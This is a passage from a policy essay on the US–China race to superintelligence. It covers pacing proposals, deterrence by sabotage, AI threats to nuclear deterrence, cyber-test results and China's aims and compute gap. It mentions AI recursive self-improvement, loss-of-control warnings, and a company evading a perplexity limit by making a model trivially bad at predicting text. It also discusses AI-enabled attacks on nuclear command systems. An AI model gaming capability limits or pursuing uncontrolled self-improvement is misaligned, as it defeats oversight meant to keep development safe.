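- A ceiling on risk, as judged by independent assessors. Their example is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month for each company, which would add up to about 11% over a year, so a government would presumably want a much lower figure.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. Developers would not cross these limits until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that this would help, but less than the alternatives. A company could cheat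 by building a model that was bad at predicting text in some trivial way, such as never using the letter Z, but extremely capable otherwise.

### An agreement with China first

Lifland disagrees more deeply with Amodei about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei hopes that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take "many years of slowdown", even with AI helping the safety researchers. If he is right, no plausible American lead is long enough. An eight-month lead could allow a five-year slowdown only if China made less than about 13% of its progress on its own. So he thinks safety probably requires an agreement with China.

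The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends the plan and considers it plausible enough to aim for, but does not forecast it. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau reads it as an argument that governments will need a treaty on compute because voluntary promises by the labs won't be enough.

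In the scenario, the international agreement comes before serious regulation at home, but Lifland now recommends that America first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. America should then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown, through Plan A or something like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, America should turn to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it can without losing to China while looking for ways to slow China down.

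Plan B is close to Amodei's proposal. He also wants to go as slowly as America's lead allows and to use export controls to extend that lead. The main difference is that Lifland would stop and negotiate before settling for this approach, whereas Amodei would keep building while America seeks an agreement.

If America stops first and the talks fail, it will begin Plan B with a smaller lead. A six-month pause would cut an eight-month lead to two months if China's progress were independent of America's, or to five months if half of that progress came from following America. Researchers could still use the pause for safety work, but they would be working on weaker models, which is a drawback if alignment research goes better late than early.

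China would also have to want the deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Even an agreement that slowed both countries equally would have this problem. At half speed, China would need 16 months instead of eight to reach America's current level, so America's lead would double in calendar time. To get a mutual deal, Salib argues, America should be ready to threaten to throttle China. China would then be choosing between second place under an agreement and a worse second place without one.

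Threats of this kind can also make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei's plan asked for both tighter chip controls and cooperation on safety, and China's foreign ministry publicly criticized the call for tighter controls (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Export controls give America something to bargain with only if it is willing to relax them in return for Chinese restraint. If America treats the controls as permanent, it has nothing to offer on chips, and China would have little reason to slow down.

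### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025, when Wang still ran the data company Scale AI. They expected neither voluntary restraint nor trust. In *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, Hendrycks (2025) says that voluntary pauses by the industry cannot stop governments from seeing AI as a means to military dominance. The strategy's three parts are deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*.

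The deterrence part is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. Because every country expects this, none of them tries. Katzke and Futerman treated the same prospect of attack as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks and his co-authors want to turn it into a stable arrangement that stops anyone from racing.

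Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means pursuing a general lead in ordinary ways, including by strengthening the economy and armed forces. As its main example, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* proposes that America design and manufacture more of its own chips, because Chinese competition could disrupt the West's advantage in them. The strategy would therefore let America keep competing in everything short of superintelligence without first trusting China.

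Deterrence works only if the threat is credible. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into separate claims, which helps find its weak points. For the threat to stop an American project, China would have to notice the project in time and be willing to attack it. The attack would have to do serious damage, and America would have to give up afterwards instead of rebuilding or retaliating. The threat can fail even if each of these four things is likely. To use invented numbers, if each had an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the threat would work only 41% of the time.

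A 41% chance of retaliation would be plenty for nuclear deterrence, because a government that miscalculates loses its cities. Under MAIM, it might lose only some data centres, which it can rebuild, so a government that believes superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage may well accept the risk. China could make the penalty worse by threatening a wider war, but America would then have more reason to doubt that China would follow through.

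Gradual progress makes the threat even less believable. Each model is only somewhat better than the last, and customers use it for ordinary work, so no single model is likely to seem worth a war. An attacker would probably wait until AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself, and by then it might be too late to stop the project. Covert cyberattacks are easier to imagine because they carry less risk of war. But an attack that looks like an accident doesn't warn anyone, and the victim can fix the damage and carry on.

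*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics of MAIM by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Because governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone adopts it as a strategy, the paper argues, it is better to agree on measures that make the situation stable. This is a good reason to set up hotlines and say clearly what would provoke an attack, but a weaker reason to rely on the threat of sabotage, because a government desperate enough to consider it may still fail to stop its rival.

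MAIM would also require America to leave its own most advanced projects open to Chinese sabotage, since it works in both directions, although America has far more compute than China and so more to lose. The competitive part of the strategy also conflicts with the deterrent part, because ordinary commercial development could look much like a superintelligence project. Chinese intelligence officers would have to tell the two apart from outside, and if they were wrong, they could let a superintelligence project succeed or start a war over a commercial product.

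## Whether superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner and his critics Katzke and Futerman disagree about whether to race, but all three assume that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage. If they are wrong, a country would gain much less from winning the race.

Superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage only if it increased that country's military power faster than rivals could copy the gains or interfere, and if it could defeat nuclear retaliation. These conditions are connected, because a rival with enough time can usually repair its deterrent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates this with the history of long-range missiles. A single missile can carry more than ten warheads, each able to destroy a city, but missiles improved too slowly for either superpower to ever fully overcome the other's deterrent.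 If America had suddenly acquired a modern missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviets still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first.

### Why America can't invade North Korea

The Stanford political scientist James Fearon makes the main sceptical case in his chapter of the Perry World House collection, which RAND published. He uses "AGI" to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence. He argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Before 1945, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally.

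Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as how strong it is. Swarms of AI drones would make America stronger on the battlefield, but a Chinese government about to be overthrown would accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

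To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a defence that stopped nearly everything the rival launched. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and deterrence, told 80,000 Hours that AI won't necessarily let one state dominate another while deterrence holds, but could make a state unrivalled if deterrence fails. According to a LawAI commentary, an AGI that broke deterrence would be a grave threat to international security whoever owned it. That is a good reason to protect deterrence, but Americans who expected deterrence to fail would still want the AGI to be American.

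### Command networks

A cyberattack on the systems that detect an attack and pass on the order to retaliate would need the least construction. The leading country would need very capable AI, plenty of compute and a way into the networks. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" of this kind that could get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

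Breaking into nuclear systems would be hard. They are already largely air-gapped, or disconnected from outside networks, and Fearon expects states to separate them more strictly if the threat grows. Some orders have to travel by radio, but the sender and receiver can add printed tables of random codes to ordinary encryption. If a code is truly random, secret and used only once, no amount of intelligence will break it. A state could also load targets into its missiles in advance so that they need no further instructions, though this would be dangerous in other ways.

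The effects of even a successful attack might last only until engineers restored communications. The leading country would have to destroy its rival's weapons or overthrow its government in that time, and it could never rehearse the attack on the real network. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge. He considers such an AI fanciful, and says that if it existed, nuclear weapons might not be among a country's five biggest problems.

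*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed opposing case. Pimpale agrees that AI probably couldn't hack launch-on-warning systems outright. But it might delay a warning or make officers doubt it, and submarine-launched missiles on a low trajectory can travel 2,000 km in about ten minutes. So a cyberattack could make a physical first strike more likely to succeed, even if it couldn't replace one.

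### Submarines and mobile launchers

The forum essay *AI and ISR* argues that a disarming strike is nearly impossible because concrete and steel protect missile silos, while submarines and mobile launchers stay hidden. Pimpale argues that finding these submarines and launchers is physically possible but has always been too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware to about a tenth.

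He says the leader would need a large constellation of radar satellites to look for missile trucks and for the wakes that moving submarines sometimes leave on the surface. Other satellites would use lasers to detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, because the satellites would detect it only briefly. America plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

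A surprise attack on a country's nuclear forces would be easiest in peacetime. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that most of the country's weapons then sit in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons whose positions are known, and only a handful of submarines are hidden at sea. A rival could respond by keeping more submarines at sea and more launchers on the move, but this costs money, and a force on constant alert is more likely to have an accident.

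The attacker also has to destroy nearly all of a rival's launchers. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only 37%. At 99.9% per launcher it rises to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. The failures might not be independent, since one software fault could leave dozens of launchers intact. As Fearon argues, nobody could run a realistic test of such an attack, so the leader would have trouble estimating these chances.

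Fearon also lists ways a rival could make its weapons harder to find. It could build decoys, hide weapons on the seabed or put missile submarines in large lakes, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be a problem no computer can solve. But an approximate solution might find most of the launchers, so the stronger objection is that finding most of them wouldn't be enough to disarm the rival.

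### Interceptors in orbit

A missile shield could stop the weapons that survived. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors stationed in space, an idea America considered in the 1980s but abandoned because of the cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the rival can always afford to add more missiles. AI then cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, which gives the defender the advantage.

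That is a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make an interceptor cost the same as a missile. Interceptors in low orbit also circle the Earth, so most are out of reach of any particular launch. But a first strike would leave fewer missiles to stop. The table combines these factors, using Pimpale's prices and invented numbers for everything else. In it, the rival pays $1 million for each extra missile.

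| Interceptor price | Interceptors needed in orbit per missile | Missiles that survive a first strike | Leader's cost to offset one extra missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | 100% | $10 million |
| $1 million | 1 | 100% | $1 million |
| $1 million | 20 | 100% | $20 million |
| $1 million | 20 | 5% | $1 million |
| $100,000 | 20 | 5% | $100,000 |

The table leaves out decoys, which would help the rival, and the cost of the first strike. It still shows why Pimpale's argument is stronger when he combines several projects, because a shield that would be hopeless against a whole arsenal might be affordable against the 5% left after a first strike.

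Pimpale's tenfold saving is harder to accept. He cites the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly, where research and development made up 28–48% of spending, administration 21–22%, and the cost of delivering products and launches 31–51%. If AI made research, development and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach tenfold, the remaining costs, which include welding and materials, would also have to fall by a factor of three to five. Pimpale expects parts to get much cheaper. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. But much of that price pays for design and testing, spread over a few units. A factory making tens of thousands of interceptors would already spread those costs over far more units, so AI would have less to save.

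Fearon adds that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by ballistic missile. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, underwater drones can approach a port, and smugglers can bring in a small bomb the way they bring in drugs. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. The leading country could use AI to search for smuggled bombs, but it would have to be confident that it had found every one.

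The rival would also see thousands of satellites going up. It could start building countermeasures years before the shield was ready, or attack the project, with the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe. Pimpale replies that the rival would be buying its countermeasures at the old prices while the leader built at the new ones. This is his main disagreement with Fearon, whose position seems stronger. A rival needs only a few weapons that the leader can't be sure of stopping, so it doesn't have to match the leader's spending. But Fearon ends his chapter by declaring that AGI "will not" repeal the nuclear revolution. His argument supports only his earlier claim that this is unlikely, because a list of known routes can't rule out one that nobody has thought of.

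### Runaway growth

Superintelligence might instead make one country rich enough to overwhelm all others without any one decisive weapon. Suppose two economies start equal, and one grows by 25% a year and the other by 5%. After five years the first is 2.4 times as large as the second, and after ten years 5.7 times. The leader would need new power stations, mines, chip factories and robots to grow that fast. A rival could copy the leader's designs, buy its products or restrict the minerals it needed.

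Fearon thinks AI's most important military effect may come from a country using it to make its defence industry much more efficient. He points out that this requires thousands of decisions by people and organisations with conflicting interests, and AI can't simply resolve those conflicts. Greater wealth wouldn't end deterrence either. America's economy is already many times the size of North Korea's, and America still can't make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

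But a great power can also lose its position without being invaded. Delaney counts China as almost totally disempowered if the Communist Party has lost power or if China is no longer a great power. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 despite having thousands of warheads. A country that fell far behind might lose its allies, its markets and eventually the confidence of its own officials. Fearon's argument doesn't exclude this, since he mostly asks whether AI lets one state conquer or coerce another. Such a collapse would probably take years, though, and the weaker country would have time to adopt the technology itself.

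### How a lead of months could grow

All four routes depend on how far ahead the leader gets. Recursive self-improvement could widen the gap very quickly. A simple model is:

time for the next generation = time for the last one × growth in difficulty ÷ growth in research speed

Suppose the first generation of AI takes six months to develop, each generation doubles the speed of research, and the work doesn't get harder. The next three generations take three months, six weeks and about three weeks, so the leader finishes four in just over 11 months. A rival six months behind on the same schedule hasn't finished its first. If the work doubles in difficulty each time, every generation takes six months and the leader stays one generation ahead. If the difficulty triples, each generation takes longer than the last, and a six-month lead soon amounts to less than one generation.

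Experiments would also slow the loop. Suppose the first generation takes six months, half spent thinking and coding and half spent waiting for experiments to run. Even if the thinking and coding became instant, each generation would still take three months, so a six-month lead would amount to two generations. Many more chips would shorten the wait, but companies have to build factories to make them.

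AI could also get more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments. If it needed only half as much computation to learn the same amount, the three months of experiments would shrink to six weeks. Better judgement can therefore partly make up for a shortage of chips, which weakens the argument that compute will slow the loop. Compute would still be a limit, because some experiments are necessary however well a researcher chooses, and a company still has to train the final model. If both countries had AI with equally good judgement, the one with more chips could run more experiments.

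AI researchers take the idea of sudden acceleration seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the experts gave at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

Even in the fastest version of the example, the rival reaches each generation six months after the leader. The gap in ability becomes enormous but lasts only six months, unless the leader has more compute, obstructs its rival or uses that time to win. Six months may be plenty of time for a cyberattack, but it is very little time to launch tens of thousands of interceptors.

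### Cyberattacks and broken codes

AI models' cyber capability has advanced quickly in 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the 32-step test would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The institute reported that a later version of Mythos Preview solved the test in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

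The AI Security Institute then built Zero Energy, its hardest network so far. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a company network with an expert-reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

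The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result makes AI attacks on ordinary companies much more plausible. It is weaker evidence that such attacks would work on nuclear command systems, which are better isolated and have people guarding them. Another test uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of that test's Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the Elite challenges.

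If only one country had such a model, it could steal secrets and plant malicious code that it might use in a war. Other countries might soon have one too. The Decoder reports that on 70 cyber tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the best closed models from four to five months earlier. At the start of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The AI Security Institute cautions that open models may not repeat the larger jumps made by later closed models. A defender with equally good AI could also find and repair its own weaknesses, and the net effect is unclear if both sides have it.

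Codebreaking could give an advantage that is harder to see. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

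If a government can exploit such a weakness before its rivals know about it, it can read messages that they think are safe. It may also be able to decrypt messages it recorded years ago, which switching to a new standard doesn't protect, so the advantage could outlast the secret. But the companies haven't named the algorithms or explained how practical an attack would be, so outsiders can't tell whether America has gained anything usable. Two companies also found weaknesses independently within months, and Anthropic and OpenAI warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". The public warning also helps China, because Chinese engineers can switch to stronger cryptography. This kind of discovery wouldn't break the random, single-use codes that could protect a launch order.

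### A large but temporary advantage

The evidence so far points more to a large but temporary or partial advantage than to a decisive one. Such an advantage could still matter a great deal. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also concedes that a state could gain greatly in conventional war, at least for a while, if it could disable its enemy's command systems and keep its own secure. But he guesses that once both sides had AGI, it would favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground, where they are exposed.

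To turn a temporary lead into a decisive advantage, a country also has to be willing to use it. America had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. If an American government would never attack China during a six-month lead, it would gain much less from that lead than the argument for racing implies. It might still fear that China would be less restrained with a lead of its own, and this is the better reason to worry about coming second.

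The RAND model of the race gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the earlier example, first place was worth 100, second place was worth 20, and accelerating alone raised a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, a gain of 24. If second place is worth 70 because the runner-up keeps its deterrent and catches up, the gain falls to 0.3 × 30, or 9. Any shared harm greater than 9 would make mutual restraint better than racing alone. The harm doesn't necessarily shrink with the prize. Fearon expects the worst dangers to come from individuals and small groups using AI to make biological and other weapons, and being ahead of China doesn't protect America from them.

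Someone who favours racing can answer that even a small chance of a decisive advantage changes the calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is decisive, and that coming second would then be worth −500. Second place is worth 13 on average, and the gain from racing alone rises to 26, slightly more than in the original example. So modest doubt about Fearon's argument can make racing as tempting as it was in that example.

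But America can lower the 10% chance by isolating its command systems, hiding more of its weapons and replacing vulnerable cryptography, whether or not it builds superintelligence first. If these measures cut the chance to 1%, the gain from racing falls back to about 11. Unlike racing, they also work for the country that comes second. China can take the same precautions, and the more secure each country's deterrent is, the less either has to fear from the other's superintelligence.

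## What China is aiming at and how far behind it is

The case for racing depends on whether China is racing to superintelligence or soon will be, and groups within China have different aims for AI. The Communist Party's leaders mostly want it widely used and under control. The founders of several AI companies say they are trying to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive expects superintelligence to follow. Local governments want AI industries of their own, and the armed forces want to use AI throughout their operations.

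### What the leadership has written

China's main policy for spreading AI is the *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 26 August 2025. The plan sets targets of more than 70% penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, told a panel at Davos that readers of the plan "cannot find any words talking about AGI", or about chips. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, he added that the government understands the importance of both but puts more emphasis on adoption.

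In its five-year plan for 2026–30, which the legislature passed in March 2026, the Chinese government promises to encourage AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI" (translation from EUCLERA's *15th Five Year Plan*). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

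Analysts disagree about what the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, means. It can mean AGI in the American sense, or just general-purpose AI, as opposed to AI built for one task. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026), written a month before the plan, found that Chinese officials mostly used it in the looser sense. After the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, used the term at a 2023 meeting, the *People's Daily* contrasted it with specialised AI. But the newspaper also called it "strong AI" that can generalise like a human, which is closer to the American sense.

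A participant in the forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that general AI gets less than half a sentence in the 140-page plan. The same participant later adds that a five-year plan's priorities usually affect which provincial leaders get promoted, so this plan will commit state resources in a way that a 2017 AI plan with the same phrase did not. The new plan sets targets of about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power and at least 100 gigawatts of offshore wind, but its sentence on general AI includes no number, date or project.

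Other parts of the plan seem more relevant to a race. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that China had pledged "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other fields. But in EUCLERA's translation, the passage on "unconventional measures" lists chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, not AI itself. Still, chips and software are among the things Chinese AI companies need most. The government also plans feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". Such a cluster could train a frontier model or serve ordinary customers, and the plan does not specify which.

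Xi Jinping compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in his July 2026 address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) calls for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" and to stay under human control. Xi didn't mention AGI or superintelligence, but he asked for better measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati calls this his first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI specifically. She doubts that it shows he shares Western researchers' worries about alignment, because the Party also uses "control" to mean political control, cybersecurity and reliance on Chinese technology.

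Official publications have since become more explicit. In July, Zhong Yan (2026) cited the attack on Hugging Face on the website of the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, to argue that loss of control is a real risk but not a reason to stop developing AI. On 16 November, *Qiushi* itself warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it still didn't call for slowing down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

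By late 2026, people writing for the Party leadership clearly knew the idea behind the race to superintelligence and discussed it mainly as a danger. Aschenbrenner expected China to become a serious competitor "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", but China may become more cautious instead. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. These officials have their own reasons to fear a system that nobody can control.

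### What the companies want

Chinese AI executives sound much more like their American counterparts. Chan quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Zhipu's chief executive says the company was founded to explore what AGI ultimately is, and Moonshot's founder says he chose the name because reaching AGI would be a moonshot. Alibaba's Eddie Wu said in a 2025 speech that AI would move beyond AGI to superintelligence "capable of iterative self-improvement".

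Some Chinese companies are also trying to build AI that improves itself. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. By November, according to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

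Chinese executives seem to differ from American ones mainly in their expectations. Chan finds that they give longer timelines and rarely talk as if the winner takes everything. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI, argued at a Tsinghua University event that once someone has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and do better in some areas. A company that believes this can aim for AGI without needing to reach it first. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, though Wu is an obvious exception.

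Announcing grand aims helps a company hire researchers and attract investors, so its spending and products are better evidence of what it is pursuing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers compete mostly on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. It names Liang and Wu as exceptions because of their interest in AGI. But this other work can also lead toward AGI, since a lab that learns to train a good model cheaply can use what it learned to train a better one.

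### Local governments and the army

Local governments used the term AGI before the five-year plan did. Beijing's city government published measures to promote AGI in 2023, but Chan finds them hard to tell apart from any other AI policy, with the usual support for computing, data and applications. Beijing and Chongqing also have institutes with AGI in their names, and a university in Hefei has a new research centre. The Beijing institute is trying to reach AGI with methods inspired by the brain, rather than by outspending OpenAI on the methods behind today's frontier models.

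The People's Liberation Army wants what it calls "intelligentised" warfare. Janes reports that the five-year plan prioritises this and emphasises AI, autonomous systems and networked information. In an essay for the army's newspaper, Li Shuwu (2026) describes AI entering every part of the armed forces and recommends testing new military theories in simulated wars. This resembles the way armies adopted electricity, through many separate improvements. But public military writing is weak evidence about secret programmes, because an army that wanted a decisive weapon would have little reason to publicise it.

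### Is the race an American story?

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a race between America and China to AGI is mostly American. He argued that American executives and officials have described a two-sided race without good evidence that China's government is racing, and that the story could come true if it leads each country to act on its fear of the other. Chan likewise thinks Washington projects its own attitudes onto Beijing. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di gives a similar account from the Chinese side, contrasting a practical "AI plus" path with an American bet on speculative breakthroughs.

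The official documents support the claim that the Chinese government was not racing to artificial general intelligence in 2025, but they are weaker evidence for that claim about China as a whole. The headline of The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* continues "but U.S. companies are", which compares a government with companies. The American government has no crash programme for superintelligence either, and the leading American labs are still separate firms. If the aims of OpenAI and Anthropic count as evidence of an American race, then the aims of DeepSeek and Alibaba should count as evidence about China.

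The difference in money is clearer. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and that Chinese companies have nothing like the resources to match it. Chinese companies may be racing as hard as they can afford to, in which case their position could change quickly if the state decided to fund them.

People who believe in the race can also reply that Beijing may be hiding its intentions. Chan answers that Chinese officials use the term AGI openly, and that a government hiding its plans would probably stop company founders from talking about AGI all the time. This is only suggestive, because the state could run a secret project while founders talk freely. A stronger reason for doubt is that such a project would need advanced chips. China has few of them, and its companies would notice if the government took theirs.

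China's intentions could change in weeks, but the factories that make advanced chips take years to build, so a Chinese leader who decided tomorrow to race would start with roughly today's hardware and researchers. China could gain ground quickly mainly by stealing model weights, although it would still need enough compute to run many copies of a stolen model and train a successor.

### Months and percentages

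A Mozilla report estimates that Chinese open models trail the American frontier by four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The AI Security Institute found a roughly similar gap of four to five months for open models on cyber tasks. Amodei's figure is longer, at 6 to 12 months. Open models are a fair stand-in for China's best because its leading labs release most of their strongest work. They are a worse guide to the gap between the two countries' unreleased models, because American companies may be testing models well ahead of the ones they sell. A race in which AI builds better AI would depend on those unreleased models.

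Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%.

The gap in test scores can shrink even if China isn't catching up. Suppose the best American model's score on a test rises from 50 to 70, 85, 93 and 97 over five quarters, and the best Chinese model always reaches each score one quarter later. The gap falls from 20 points to 4 because scores can't go above 100, but China stays three months behind throughout. To tell whether China is gaining, we need to measure how much later its models reach each score, or use harder tests.

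Individual rankings also go out of date quickly. In a September essay on AI governance, Zhou Li (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth of 189 models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, above GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. These results are impressive, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later.

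### Chips and electricity

The gap in hardware is much wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Horinger has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. A training run that took a month on all of Colossus 2 would therefore take about 14 months on all of Horinger, if both used their chips equally well. Epoch AI attributes the gap to Huawei making far fewer chips than Nvidia, and to its best chips using more energy for the same work.

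Electricity is one of China's strengths. Yang Jianlei (2026), in a Party journal, lists the world's largest power industry first among the country's advantages in AI, followed by its complete range of industries, its many places to use AI, its data and its system of government. He names high-end training chips as the main bottleneck. Zhou says the hard limit worldwide has moved from chips to power. If both are right, America's main shortage is electricity to run its chips, while China's is the chips themselves.

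A simple calculation shows how strange it is that Chinese models are so close. If a lab's results depended only on compute, its lag would be

months behind = 12 × log(rival's compute ÷ own compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute)

Kahl estimates that America controls about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, a sevenfold difference. If the compute behind the best models grew fourfold each year (an invented figure), that difference would put China about 17 months behind. If the true lag is four months, something other than compute has made up the other 13. This is only a rough guide, because the national totals don't show how much each company spends on training, but any plausible numbers would still leave a gap to explain.

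### How the gap closes

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide the capabilities of Chinese models into two parts. China produces some itself, with its own chips, researchers and data. The rest comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, training on American models' answers, spying, staff who return from American labs, practice environments that Chinese labs buy, and the help that American models give to Chinese engineers. The American share determines how much China would slow down if American companies did.

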